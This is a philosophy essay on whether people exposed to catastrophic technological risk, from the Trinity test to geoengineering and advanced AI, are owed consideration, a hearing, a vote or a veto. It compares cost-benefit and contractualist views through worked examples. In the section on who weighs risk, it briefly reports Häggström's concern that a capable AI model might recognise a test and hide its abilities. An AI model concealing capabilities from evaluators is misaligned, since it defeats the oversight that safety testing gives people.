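# Whether people exposed to catastrophic technological risk are owed a say in the decision

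## Being counted, being heard and being able to refuse

Some technologies carry a small chance of killing a very large number of people, most of whom had no part in the decision to use them. The oldest examples are nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and newer ones include geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), genetic research and advanced artificial intelligence. Those who run such projects usually accept that they must consider other people's safety. But people disagree about whether they must also give those at risk a say, because informed people differ widely over how much risk is worth taking.

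Sven Ove Hansson writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) that moral philosophers traditionally judged acts whose results were certain and left uncertain ones to decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. Hansson thinks this division misses moral differences. Throwing a brick at a person from a high building differs morally from throwing one without checking whether anybody is below, and a table of probabilities does not obviously capture the difference. The table also does not show whether the person below chose the risk, accepted it or had no say.

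### The Trinity test

In the summer of 1942, at a Berkeley meeting of physicists working towards an atomic bomb, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, in a reaction that could sustain itself and spread around the planet. Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division, thought this very unlikely. J. Robert Oppenheimer still took the matter to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled that they both saw a need for more experiments. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the physicists could not rule out ignition because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The bomb test, codenamed Trinity, went ahead in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

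The written analysis came a year after the explosion. In it Teller and two colleagues argued that hot air would always lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could supply it. But they concluded that further work was "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support. Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory made the missing measurements in the 1950s and found fusion even less likely than Teller's group had assumed.

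Accounts differ on how much doubt remained in July 1945. Bethe said in a 1991 interview, published in full in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had been completely certain. Compton, who had not seen the calculations, kept worrying. According to Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, and Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood Compton altogether. If the larger number is right, Compton set a threshold equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths without consulting the world's roughly 2.3 billion people.

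People near the site faced a less speculative danger from radioactive dust. Documents at the National Security Archive show that before the test two scientists, J. O. Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned in a memorandum of a "definite danger" that the dust would fall on nearby towns and force their evacuation. Wartime secrecy prevented consultation with the towns and any outside review of the ignition calculations. Time reported that Bethe assured a Senate committee that setting fire to the air or the sea was "extremely unlikely", but he did so once the bomb existed, too late to affect the Trinity test.

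*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025) recalls Trinity alongside the case of a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. The bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent probability of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passenger sensibly declines. Häggström uses the case to criticise the conduct of AI companies, but it also bears on Trinity. The driver proposes something far more reckless than anything the physicists did, and for a far pettier reason, but he asks while a refusal can still stop him. A few people in a car can decide in seconds, whereas the physicists could not have consulted the world without telling an enemy what they were building. That is an excuse for not asking, but it doesn't settle whether they needed permission.

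### Risk and the people exposed to it

A *risk imposition* is an act or policy that gives other people a chance of harm they did not choose. Driving through a town is one, and so was the Trinity nuclear test. A *catastrophic risk* is a chance of death or ruin on a very large scale, up to human extinction. The *affected public* is everyone exposed to the risk, in any country, whether or not they benefit. At Trinity, people living downwind were exposed to the risk from fallout, and everyone alive was exposed to the risk that the test would ignite the atmosphere.

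Analysts often state the size of a risk as expected deaths, the probability of an accident multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Kent applied this measure to a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Physicists had tried to reassure the public with an upper limit of 2 in 100 million on the chance that the experiments would destroy the Earth. Multiplied by six billion people, that limit allows up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent argues that no government would have authorised a collider certain to kill 120 people. The true risk may well have been zero, as he also says. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the panel behind the figure, called the multiplication "absurd". Expected deaths do not account for extra caution about large disasters. On that measure, a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death is twice as bad as a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths, although a cautious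 person might reasonably fear the larger disaster more.

*Acceptable risk* means the highest probability of a given harm that someone judges worth taking for the expected benefit. There is no such level apart from the person or body who sets it. When an organisation adopts a level for its own decisions, that level is its *risk tolerance*. Thoughtful people differ enormously on the level they would accept. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from AI because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Kent, reasoning from British rules on radioactive waste, sets a ceiling of one in a million billion per year for a catastrophe that kills everyone. Better arithmetic would not resolve this difference, which looks like *reasonable disagreement*, the kind that persists among informed people reasoning in good faith.

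Even an agreed limit on the risk of extinction from each new AI model would not by itself limit the total risk. If 2 per cent is tolerable for one model, it is presumably tolerable for the next, and Häggström points out that the probabilities accumulate. After thirty-five models with that risk, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

### Four things a person at risk might be owed

The least that anyone might owe a person at risk is *consideration*, which means weighing her interests whether or not she is asked about them. The Trinity physicists gave the world this much when they stopped to check whether their bomb would kill everybody. The philosopher Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives them credit for checking, since other teams might have dismissed the worry.

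A hearing requires more of the decider. The person at risk can object before the decision, and the decider must answer with reasons that she and others can examine, though he need not give way. Bethe's appearance before the Senate committee does not count as a hearing on Trinity, because nobody could object before the decision. With a vote, the person at risk no longer depends on persuading the decider, though she may be outvoted. Hearings and votes are both forms of *voice*, an assured power to influence the decision. Because the power must be assured, a taxi driver who asks his passengers out of politeness, but would jump the bridge whatever they answered, has not given them a voice.

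A *veto* is the power of one person or group to block a decision alone. Each taxi passenger has one if the driver treats a single refusal as final. That is workable for a few people in a car, but if every resident of a town had a veto, anyone could forbid anyone else to drive there. Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, predicts "a society of stalemates". A vote avoids the stalemate but needs a rule about who can vote. One proposed rule is the *all-affected principle*, that everyone affected by a decision should be able to take part in making it.

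### Good outcomes and legitimate decisions

The atmosphere did not catch fire, but that alone does not vindicate the people who took the chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an official who sends a very heavy transport across an unreinforced bridge with a 50 per cent chance of collapse. The bridge holds, but most people would still say that the official decided badly. The physicists had much better grounds for confidence than the official, but Ord is wary of reading too much into their success. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had developed the first atomic bomb, calculated the yield of the Castle Bravo thermonuclear bomb on the assumption that one isotope of lithium would contribute no energy. It contributed more than the isotope they were counting on, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force.

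Ord's other complaint would apply even if the ignition calculation had been flawless. Arguably, he writes, it was not for one nation, let alone a handful of scientists, to decide for the rest of humanity whether the checking had been thorough enough. This complaint is about *legitimacy*, the standing to make a decision for others, which is different from making a good decision. Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* describes a similar idea for states: a legitimate state may issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. A decision can also be legitimate without being good, as when a fair vote approves a ruinous project.

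The philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", when true, is a far better answer than "because there are more of us". In *Political authority and expertise*, Peter argues that expertise can ground legitimate authority, but that political decisions often concern complex matters on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise.

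The Trinity test suggests a possible limit to deferring to experts. Bethe's knowledge of nuclear reactions was about as robust as expertise gets, and it bore directly on whether the air could burn. But it gave him no special insight into whether a three-in-a-million chance of that, had that been the real figure, was worth accepting to get the bomb. Caplan's answer is strong on how likely a catastrophe is but much weaker on whether the risk is acceptable, because it is unclear what "knowing best" would mean for that question.

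### What sets catastrophic risk apart

People put up with many risks they never agreed to, and societies have ways of making this tolerable. Someone who distrusts aeroplanes can take the train. A court can order a careless driver to pay for the injuries he caused, and a regulator can withdraw a drug after the first bad reactions.

People cannot opt out of a catastrophe on the largest scale or be compensated for it afterwards. In July 1945, nobody could have opted out of the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The harm cannot be undone, and after an extinction no one would be left to pay or receive compensation. In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Madeleine Hayenhjelm gives reparability moral weight of its own, proposing limits on risk that depend on whether anyone could realistically repair the damage. If she is right, a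 promise to make good any losses cannot justify a catastrophic risk, though it can sometimes justify an ordinary one. A right to sue, or any other claim that takes effect only after the harm, is worth little here, so the people at risk must receive whatever they are owed before the decision is made.

That does not settle the matter in favour of caution, because refusing a technology can also lead to deaths, including among people who had no say in the refusal.

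### An example in numbers

A hypothetical case separates the issues. A firm plans a project that exposes 10 million people to the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Two million of them are the firm's customers. The other 8 million are *non-users*, who neither buy nor use the product but are exposed to its risk. The firm puts the probability of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, and its critics put it at 1 in 1,000. If all goes well, the project saves 1,000 lives, all among the customers.

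| | Customers | Non-users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 2 million | 8 million | 10 million |
| Expected deaths, firm's estimate | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Expected deaths, critics' estimate | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Lives saved | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

By the firm's estimate, the project saves a net 900 lives, but by the critics' estimate it causes a net loss of 9,000, and even the customers are worse off. Lives saved and lost are equal at a probability of 1 in 10,000, which lies between the two estimates. Two decision-makers could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if both cared equally about all 10 million people, because goodwill would not help them choose between the estimates.

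If the firm's estimate is correct, 20 customers can be expected to die and 1,000 to be saved, so customers as a group benefit greatly. Non-users bear the other 80 expected deaths and gain nothing, which the net total of 900 lives saved does not show.

If a firm owes these people only consideration, it may count the 80 deaths, find that the benefits outweigh them and proceed. If it owes them a hearing, it must first explain to the non-users why its estimate of the probability is a hundred times lower than the critics', and why non-users should carry most of the risk. In a vote, the non-users would outnumber the customers by four to one. If each person had a veto, any one of the 10 million could stop the project, and the 1,000 customers it would have saved would die.

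## The case that fair consideration is enough

The firm estimates that a vote on its project would probably produce the wrong result. The project would save a net 900 lives, but the non-users would gain nothing from it and have enough votes to stop it. A decision-maker who counted every life equally would let it go ahead.

Supporters of this view hold that a decider owes people at risk fair consideration and nothing more. The duty is more demanding than it sounds, because an impartial decider cannot count a customer's life for more than a non-user's, or prefer an estimate because it is convenient. Some supporters defend the view by judging procedures on their results. Others distrust adding up harms and benefits across people, and ask whether the decider could justify the risk to each person separately.

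### Judging procedures by their results

In *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, the philosopher Richard Arneson (2004) argues that a person has a right to political power only so far as giving it to her produces the best consequences overall. He applies an idea voiced by a character in Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, that things belong to the people who are good for them. On this view, known as instrumentalism, birth gives nobles no right to rule and ordinary citizens no right to an equal say. Arneson still supports democracy. The article *Debate* extends instrumentalism to legitimacy. On this account, when democratic government is legitimate, it is because it works out better for people over time than any feasible alternative.

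The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* sets out an argument by Arneson for instrumentalism. Political power is the power of some people over others, and only the interests or rights of the people subject to it can justify it. So only the quality of the decisions could justify any distribution of power. Arneson has governments in mind, but a vote on the firm's project would also be an exercise of power, since the non-users could vote to leave 1,000 customers to die.

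Taken literally, though, the premise is a problem for the firm, because its project does not benefit the non-users subject to its power. An instrumentalist would instead have to defend a general rule that society should let beneficial projects go ahead. Such a rule may leave nearly everyone better off, because the non-users of one product are the customers of another. This argument is plausible for ordinary risks, but less persuasive when a single project could kill everybody before the benefits of the others arrive.

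Instrumentalists accept voting where it produces good results. John Stuart Mill thought that sharing power forces rulers to attend to more people's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some evidence for this, noting that African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965. Bennett (2017), in *Democracy and its relationship with the market*, defends a version of instrumentalism that favours whichever political system best promotes the knowledge and moral motivation of decision-makers. A specialist agency might well know more about a technical risk than an electorate does, though this depends partly on how well the public can judge such risks.

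Governments often apply this approach through cost-benefit analysis. Analysts estimate the probability and size of each harm, place harms and benefits on a common scale, usually money, and recommend the option with the greatest net benefit. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a prominent defender of the method, but he proposes a separate rule for disasters, which he calls the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the principle would justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence that AI threatens human existence. Sunstein still wants governments to choose the cheapest ways of reducing a risk.

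European law gives less weight to cost. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* recounts that the European Commission declared in 2000 that economic cost-benefit analysis alone cannot settle whether a precaution is proportionate, and that the EU's General Court has put public health, safety and the environment ahead of economic interests. The two approaches differ over how heavily to weigh a danger, but a regulator could follow either without asking anyone exposed to it.

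### Expected deaths when everyone could die

Counting expected deaths can protect people who have no say in a decision, and it protects them a great deal when the stakes are extreme. Häggström imagines an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. That comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single technical product. A firm that accepted this figure would need to save more than 8,000 lives to justify the release, even if it were 99.9999 per cent sure that nothing would go wrong.

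Häggström nevertheless declines to call the risk forbidden based on that figure alone. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any earthly loss. Decision theorists still dispute whether such reasoning is valid.

The difficulty grows if the calculation includes future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate is that 10 million billion people could yet live on Earth. On that number, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 10 billion expected deaths. Bostrom also offers much larger estimates, which assume that humanity settles other galaxies or that human minds come to run on computers. With some of those estimates, even a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of extinction means trillions of expected deaths. Häggström suspects that his chance of setting off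 a global catastrophe is higher than that whenever he crosses a street, since chance encounters in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. Anyone who took the larger calculations literally would therefore have to avoid even ordinary acts like crossing a street.

Häggström gives the 8,000 deaths "very serious weight" but does not say how large a benefit would outweigh them. His case against the AI companies does not depend on the answer, because he puts the risk of extinction from AI in double-digit percentages and thinks developers should have to show otherwise before they release a model. If the risk were one in a million, two impartial deciders could agree on the probability and still reach different decisions. It is a further question whether such disagreement gives other people a claim to a say.

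### Justifying a risk to each person

In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is permissible if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on her own behalf, so the decider compares complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, recalls Scanlon's example of Jones, who is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would be upset, but none of them has a complaint nearly as strong as his, so Jones must be rescued.

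Nobody has a veto in this theory, even though it is framed in terms of rejecting principles. The decider works out what each person could reasonably object to, including objections nobody will raise, without having to hear from Jones or give the viewers a vote. This kind of contractualism is therefore a theory of consideration, though a more individual one than cost-benefit analysis.

Fair consideration is harder to apply when nobody knows who will be harmed. *Ex ante* contractualists assess complaints before the outcome and discount each harm by its probability. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) examines Johann Frick's example of a million children with a fatal virus. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, so about 1,000 would die.

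Suppose that for one of the children, Ann, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The risky vaccine then has an expected value of 9.99 for Ann, against 8 for the safe one. Anybody choosing for Ann alone would pick the risky vaccine, and the same holds for every other child. Frick therefore recommends it. Whatever happens, the decider can tell each child that the choice was in her best interest at the time.

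*Ex post* contractualists judge a choice by its outcome. If all the children get the risky vaccine, at least one will almost certainly die, and that child's complaint, counted at full strength, outweighs any complaint about a paralysed leg. Scanlon once reasoned this way, but Rüger notes that he later changed his position and credited Frick's work.

The usual criticism of the ex post view is that it forbids too much. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people are in his position, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of injury from falling aircraft parts, so some of them will almost certainly get hurt. An ex ante contractualist allows air travel because each person's risk is tiny. An ex post contractualist must forbid it unless the victims are fully compensated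 for their injuries, which is impossible if the debris kills them. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that many contractualist principles are themselves forms of aggregation, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct.

The ex ante view also has trouble explaining what is owed to people who are harmed. Endörfer supposes that $500,000 would fully compensate Jeb for losing an arm. If the risk of losing it is one in a million, the expected value of that compensation is 50 cents. Before the accident, a risk-neutral person has no reason to prefer a promise of $500,000 for a lost arm over 50 cents now. Ex ante contractualists therefore cannot explain why someone who had paid Jeb 50 cents would owe him more after he lost the arm. Endörfer plausibly calls this callous.

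Rüger objects that the ex ante view gives too much weight to what the decider happens to know. Suppose a villain has put twenty-six hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and the rest of heavy glass. If he fires at the ordinary box, he will kill Zeta, who is inside. If he fires at the others, the twenty-five people inside will survive because the glass is heavy, but with fairly minor disfigurements. A contractualist asked to choose must save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque, so that any hostage might be behind the ordinary glass, each hostage has slightly better prospects if the villain fires at that box. An ex ante contractualist must then let the person inside die.

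Steuwer's *objective ex ante* contractualism can avoid this result. He distinguishes chances, which are features of the world, from degrees of confidence, which depend on what somebody knows. Suppose a dust cloud will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. She is doomed, and her complaint counts in full even if the government cannot tell which of 40 million people she is. If a roulette wheel picked the victim at random instead, each Californian would face a 1 in 40 million chance of being killed, and the victim would merely be unlucky. Steuwer gives doomed victims the stronger complaint because they never had a chance of escape. By the same reasoning, the hostage behind the ordinary glass is doomed whether or not anyone can see her.

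### The firm's project, person by person

Each of the firm's 2 million customers has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being among the 1,000 people whom the project saves. By the firm's estimate, each also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in the catastrophe, so the project is fifty times more likely to save a customer than to kill him. Non-users face the same risk with no chance of being saved. Stopping the project would therefore raise a customer's net risk of death by 49 in 100,000, while going ahead would raise a non-user's by 1 in 100,000. An ex ante contractualist compares these two complaints and lets the project proceed because the customer's is stronger. By the critics' estimate, even customers are more likely to die than to benefit, so the project must stop.

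Ex post contractualism, notorious for forbidding air travel, has the stranger result of allowing a project that saves 1,000 people but causes 10,000 expected deaths. If the project stops, some customer will almost certainly die without it, so his complaint has nearly full strength. If the project goes ahead, the catastrophe will kill everybody or nobody, and probably nobody. Even the worst-off non-user must therefore discount her complaint by the chance that she dies, which is 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 1,000 on the critics' estimate. The customer's complaint is stronger on either estimate.

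Objective ex ante contractualists need to know whether it is already settled which customers need saving. If 1,000 customers are already fatally ill and the product is their cure, they will die without it, so their complaint outweighs the non-users' on either estimate. If luck will determine which customers need saving, the verdicts are the same as on the ordinary ex ante view.

| Version of contractualism | Estimate | Customer's complaint against stopping | Non-user's complaint against proceeding | Result |
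|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Firm's | 49 in 100,000 chance of death | 1 in 100,000 chance of death | Proceed |
| Ex ante | Critics' | None | 1 in 1,000 chance of death | Stop |
| Ex post | Firm's | Almost certain death | 1 in 100,000 chance of death | Proceed |
| Ex post | Critics' | Almost certain death | 1 in 1,000 chance of death | Proceed |
| Objective ex ante, customers already ill | Either | Almost certain death | As above | Proceed |
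| Objective ex ante, luck decides who needs saving | Either | As for ex ante | As for ex ante | As for ex ante |

The objective results assume that the catastrophe is a matter of chance, like the failure of a valve. But at Trinity, whether the air could burn was a fixed fact of physics, so in Steuwer's terms everyone on Earth was either doomed or perfectly safe, and the physicists could rely only on their degree of confidence.

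Steuwer uses an example to show why shared catastrophes are a problem for contractualism. A gas drifting towards California has a 1 in 40 million chance of turning toxic and killing all 40 million inhabitants. The expected toll is one death, the same as for the roulette wheel. But because everyone shares the same fate, no individual has more than a trivial complaint, whether the decider looks at prospects or at outcomes. Steuwer concludes that even an ex post contractualist should accept the gas if the alternative is that one man loses a leg. The contractualist could avoid this by multiplying each complaint by the number of people who share it, but doing the same for the football fans would justify leaving Jones to his shocks.

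Contractualism is therefore at its weakest on the risks at issue here, because its comparison ignores the number of people exposed. A non-user's complaint is equally strong whether there are 8 million people like her or 8 billion. If the probability of catastrophe were 1 in 5,000, the firm's project would cause 2,000 expected deaths and save 1,000 lives, and an ex ante contractualist would still approve it, since each customer would gain more than each non-user lost. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism then AMF* similarly concludes that a contractualist should prefer near-certain help for the world's poorest people, such as the work of the Against Malaria Foundation, to efforts against existential risk.

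Most philosophers who believe in rights think that a decider may override those rights to prevent a moral catastrophe, and Steuwer suggests that contractualism could allow a similar exception once the number of statistical victims is large enough. For a threat to all humanity, the contractualist's verdict would depend almost entirely on that exception. The contractualist would be back to counting expected deaths, with the same doubts about tiny probabilities that trouble Häggström.

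### Who does the weighing

Both defences assume an honest and impartial decider. In the example, the firm itself supplies the figure of 1 in 100,000 and profits if others believe it. The figure matters because, on the critics' estimate, both a count of expected deaths and the ex ante view would rule out the project.

Häggström describes a real arrangement of this kind. Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, the company tested its own models for dangerous abilities in four areas, including cybersecurity and autonomous action. It graded the risk from low to critical and applied its own rules about which grades allowed release. Earlier that year, in its technical report on GPT-4, the company had judged the model "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and had added that a full account of the risks would need further research.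 It released GPT-4 anyway. This reminds Häggström of the physicists' report on igniting the atmosphere.

The natural reply is to have outsiders estimate the risk instead of the firm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that they can at least produce an estimate. It is a Delphi study, a method that pools expert judgements over several rounds, with 272 participants. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5 per cent, assuming that governments and organisations added no new safeguards specific to AI. That estimate may not be accurate, but no firm chose it to suit a product launch. Assessors with access to a firm's systems could presumably produce a better one than a panel answering general questions.

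But independence removes only the firm's bias. Häggström also objects that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Outside testers face both difficulties too. Somebody must also appoint the assessors and decide what happens when they contradict the firm. If the firm can ignore them, the non-users are no safer than before.

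A decider can also misread the interests of people who take no part in the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents an argument for democracy that starts from the fact that people's ideas of one another's interests are fallible and biased. It also cites John Dewey, who thought that even experts who know how to solve a problem need the public to tell them where the problems are. The firm in the example counts deaths, but a non-user might care just as much about whether an evacuation would scatter her town, or whether her grandchildren will still face the risk after the product is off the market.

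Defenders of consideration can answer that the firm should find out. It could survey a random sample of non-users, or a government could appoint an advocate to argue for them. An advocate has a real advantage over a ballot, because she could also speak for small children and people not yet born, who could not vote under any system. But a survey covers only what its designers thought to ask, and an advocate may misunderstand the people she speaks for, who cannot dismiss her.

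Whether these replies concede some voice depends on the powers that come with them. A survey concedes none if the firm is free to ignore the results. Independent assessors can restrain the firm without giving the people at risk any power. The advocate gives the non-users a hearing, and so a voice, only if the firm must answer her objections before it decides. Otherwise the firm can disregard her, however perceptive she is. The reply works best when it gives the non-users some of the say that, on this view, nobody owes them.

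An instrumentalist can accept this. She would say the firm should provide a hearing as a safeguard because it improves decisions, and that society could drop hearings if something else worked better. But in her view, non-users have no complaint left once the firm has weighed their interests accurately and impartially, even if nobody asked them.

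## The case that each person may refuse

Doctors cannot operate on a hospital patient who refuses, even if they have weighed her interests perfectly and all agree on what she needs. The firm's non-users have no such power to refuse. Some philosophers and engineers think that people exposed to a dangerous technology should have it. The firm would then need permission from all 10 million people before it started, and the Trinity physicists would have needed permission from everyone on Earth.

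### What a patient's refusal protects

*Informed consent* is the voluntary agreement of a competent adult who understands what a doctor or researcher proposes to do to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* contrasts this requirement with Plato's view that the sick should go to a physician just as citizens should go to whoever is able to govern. Most people now reject both Plato's politics and his medical ethics. The medical ethics is harder to argue against, because a democrat can appeal to the wisdom of large numbers, but that appeal doesn't support letting one untrained patient overrule any number of specialists.

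The rule developed largely in response to past abuses. Fisher and Lightner (2009), in *Entering the Social Experiment*, trace it from the Nuremberg Code, which followed German and Japanese experiments on human subjects in the Second World War, to the American Belmont Report of 1979. The Belmont Report followed the Tuskegee studies, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

The rule seems partly to protect the body itself. Its most obvious purpose is to protect patients from overconfident doctors and ambitious researchers, but that does not explain why a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds even if she will die without it. Bioethicists usually explain her right by autonomy, a person's control over her own life according to her own values. But a patient who refuses surgery because he has misunderstood the facts is not choosing autonomously,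 and surgeons still may not strap him down and operate. Autonomy also does not explain why a doctor who examines a man's testicles without permission does something much worse than one who inspects a mole on his cheek from across the desk, since neither interferes more than the other with the man's plans.

Fallout and poison invade bodies too, so there is a real basis for extending the patient's right of refusal to technology. However, a patient's refusal settles only her own treatment, while someone who vetoes a life-saving technology decides for everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also limits the rule to cases where refusal does not put third parties in severe jeopardy, and such a veto may endanger a great many of them.

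### Engineering as an experiment on society

The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger made an influential attempt to extend consent from medicine to engineering. In a passage that Fisher and Lightner quote, they describe engineering as a society-wide experiment that "is performed on persons, not on inanimate objects". They therefore argue that engineers should advise the public as a responsible physician advises a patient about a drug's side effects, and respect people's freedom to decide whether to enter the experiment. Daniel Sarewitz and Edward Woodhouse later compared the development of nanotechnology to a clinical trial on society. Kristin Shrader-Frechette went further. Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016) report in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships* that she considers it a primary duty of governments to help citizens attain a right to consent to the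 risks of nanomaterials.

Fisher and Lightner note that the analogy with medicine is imperfect because doctors study the human body before they warn patients about side effects, but engineers do not study how societies react to new technologies. Engineers may therefore not know what to disclose. At best, they can describe several possible outcomes without predicting one.

Spruit and colleagues think people can consent despite uncertainty. Volunteers in drug trials also face unknown side effects, and researchers can tell them what remains unknown. This seems right as far as it goes, since the Trinity physicists could have admitted the gap in their measurements. But volunteers can refuse to join a drug trial, while people exposed to the Trinity test had no such option because they could not avoid breathing the atmosphere.

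### Hansson's objections

Hansson thinks these attempts to extend consent fail. He argues that informed consent works when a doctor deals with patients one at a time, but not when an engineer or planner has to deal with affected people collectively.

First, unlike a surgeon, who knows whose body she will cut, the engineer cannot say exactly whose consent she needs. The firm counts 10 million people, but the actual number would depend on the wind, how long the danger lasted and who moved into the area next year. If everyone must consent, missing a single household makes the consent incomplete. The group is easier to define when a risk threatens the whole planet, because it includes everybody, but it still has no boundary in time. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, points out that explicit consent to altering the climate would require the agreement of people who do not exist yet.

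Requiring consent also gives each person a veto, which Hansson thinks nobody could realistically give to everyone an engineering project affects. The more people who must agree, the less likely it is that they all will. If each person independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that *n* people all agree is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>.

| People asked | Expected refusals | Chance that everyone agrees |
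|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 10 million | 10,000 | About 1 in 10<sup>4,345</sup> |

With 693 people, a refusal is already more likely than not. The firm would have even odds of unanimous agreement among 10 million people only if each person's chance of refusing were about 1 in 14 million.

Neighbours talk to each other and read the same news, so their answers are not independent. If 10,000 people always answered alike, with a 0.1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that they would all consent would be 99.9 per cent. But a handful of people who made up their own minds would lower that chance, and 0.1 per cent is a very low refusal rate for a project that might kill the people asked. Anyone who realised that the firm needed her signature could also hold out for money, even if she did not mind the risk.

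Hansson's main objection to informed consent would remain even if everybody signed. Informed consent focuses on whether the public accepts a finished proposal, much as a patient normally accepts or refuses a treatment that somebody else has worked out. A veto alone gives people who live near a proposed plant too much power over the final decision and too little over the planning that precedes it. They may want a different site, a safer design or another way of meeting the same need, and they can only get these by taking part while the planners are still developing the options.

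He does leave room for consent between a company and individual people, such as its customers and employees. Spruit and colleagues find difficulties even in these relationships. An employee who needs her wages may not feel free to refuse contact with a risky material, and a shopper is usually too distant from a manufacturer to learn much about what it sells. They also note that no amount of reflection makes up for a lack of alternatives. In the numerical example, the firm could at best get consent from its 2 million customers. The 8 million non-users have stronger grounds for complaint, but they have no transaction with the firm that they could refuse.

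### Artificial intelligence and geoengineering

Häggström applies Hansson's argument to the companies building advanced AI. He finds it plausible at first that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would act immorally by risking other people's lives without their informed consent. But if everyone had a veto, the technological progress that has created so much wealth would stop. If people had anything less, they would lack the right to opt out, and Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that arrangement informed consent. Häggström accepts that the medical concept does not suit decisions of this size. He still thinks the companies need the population's collective consent to go ahead, given through democratic elections, which is a different kind of claim from a right to refuse.

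Geoengineering is perhaps the closest parallel, as Häggström says, because it too could affect virtually everyone. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Under the Oxford Principles, a leading set of proposals for governing such research, researchers should notify and consult the people affected and "ideally" obtain their prior informed consent. Wong doubts that such consent is attainable, because scientists do not understand the effects well enough to inform people fully, and agreement is hardly voluntary when nobody can opt out.

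In both cases, a refusal stops a new risk but leaves old ones in place. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that, in a worsening climate, consent to solar geoengineering is not absolute and others can override a refusal. A farmer facing drought never consented to the warming that caused it, and might reasonably ask why somebody else's refusal should leave her exposed to it.

A defender of the veto could answer that failing to rescue people is different from harming them. Nobody may take a kidney from an unwilling donor, even to save a life. Likewise, the non-users would not kill the firm's 1,000 customers by refusing, and they have no obligation to take part in the rescue. This is a serious reply, but the donor is certain to lose a kidney, while each non-user would face a 1 in 100,000 chance of death on the firm's estimate. People impose risks of that size on each other all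 the time. A non-user who claims the right to forbid this risk needs to explain why she has no right to forbid the others.

### A right against risk

Some philosophers start from a moral right rather than from consent procedures. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, imagines a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour. The chamber is empty and the neighbour never finds out. The man has still wronged him, and a bystander would have been justified in using force to stop him. The natural explanation is that people have a right not to be put at risk of harm, as well as a right not to be harmed.

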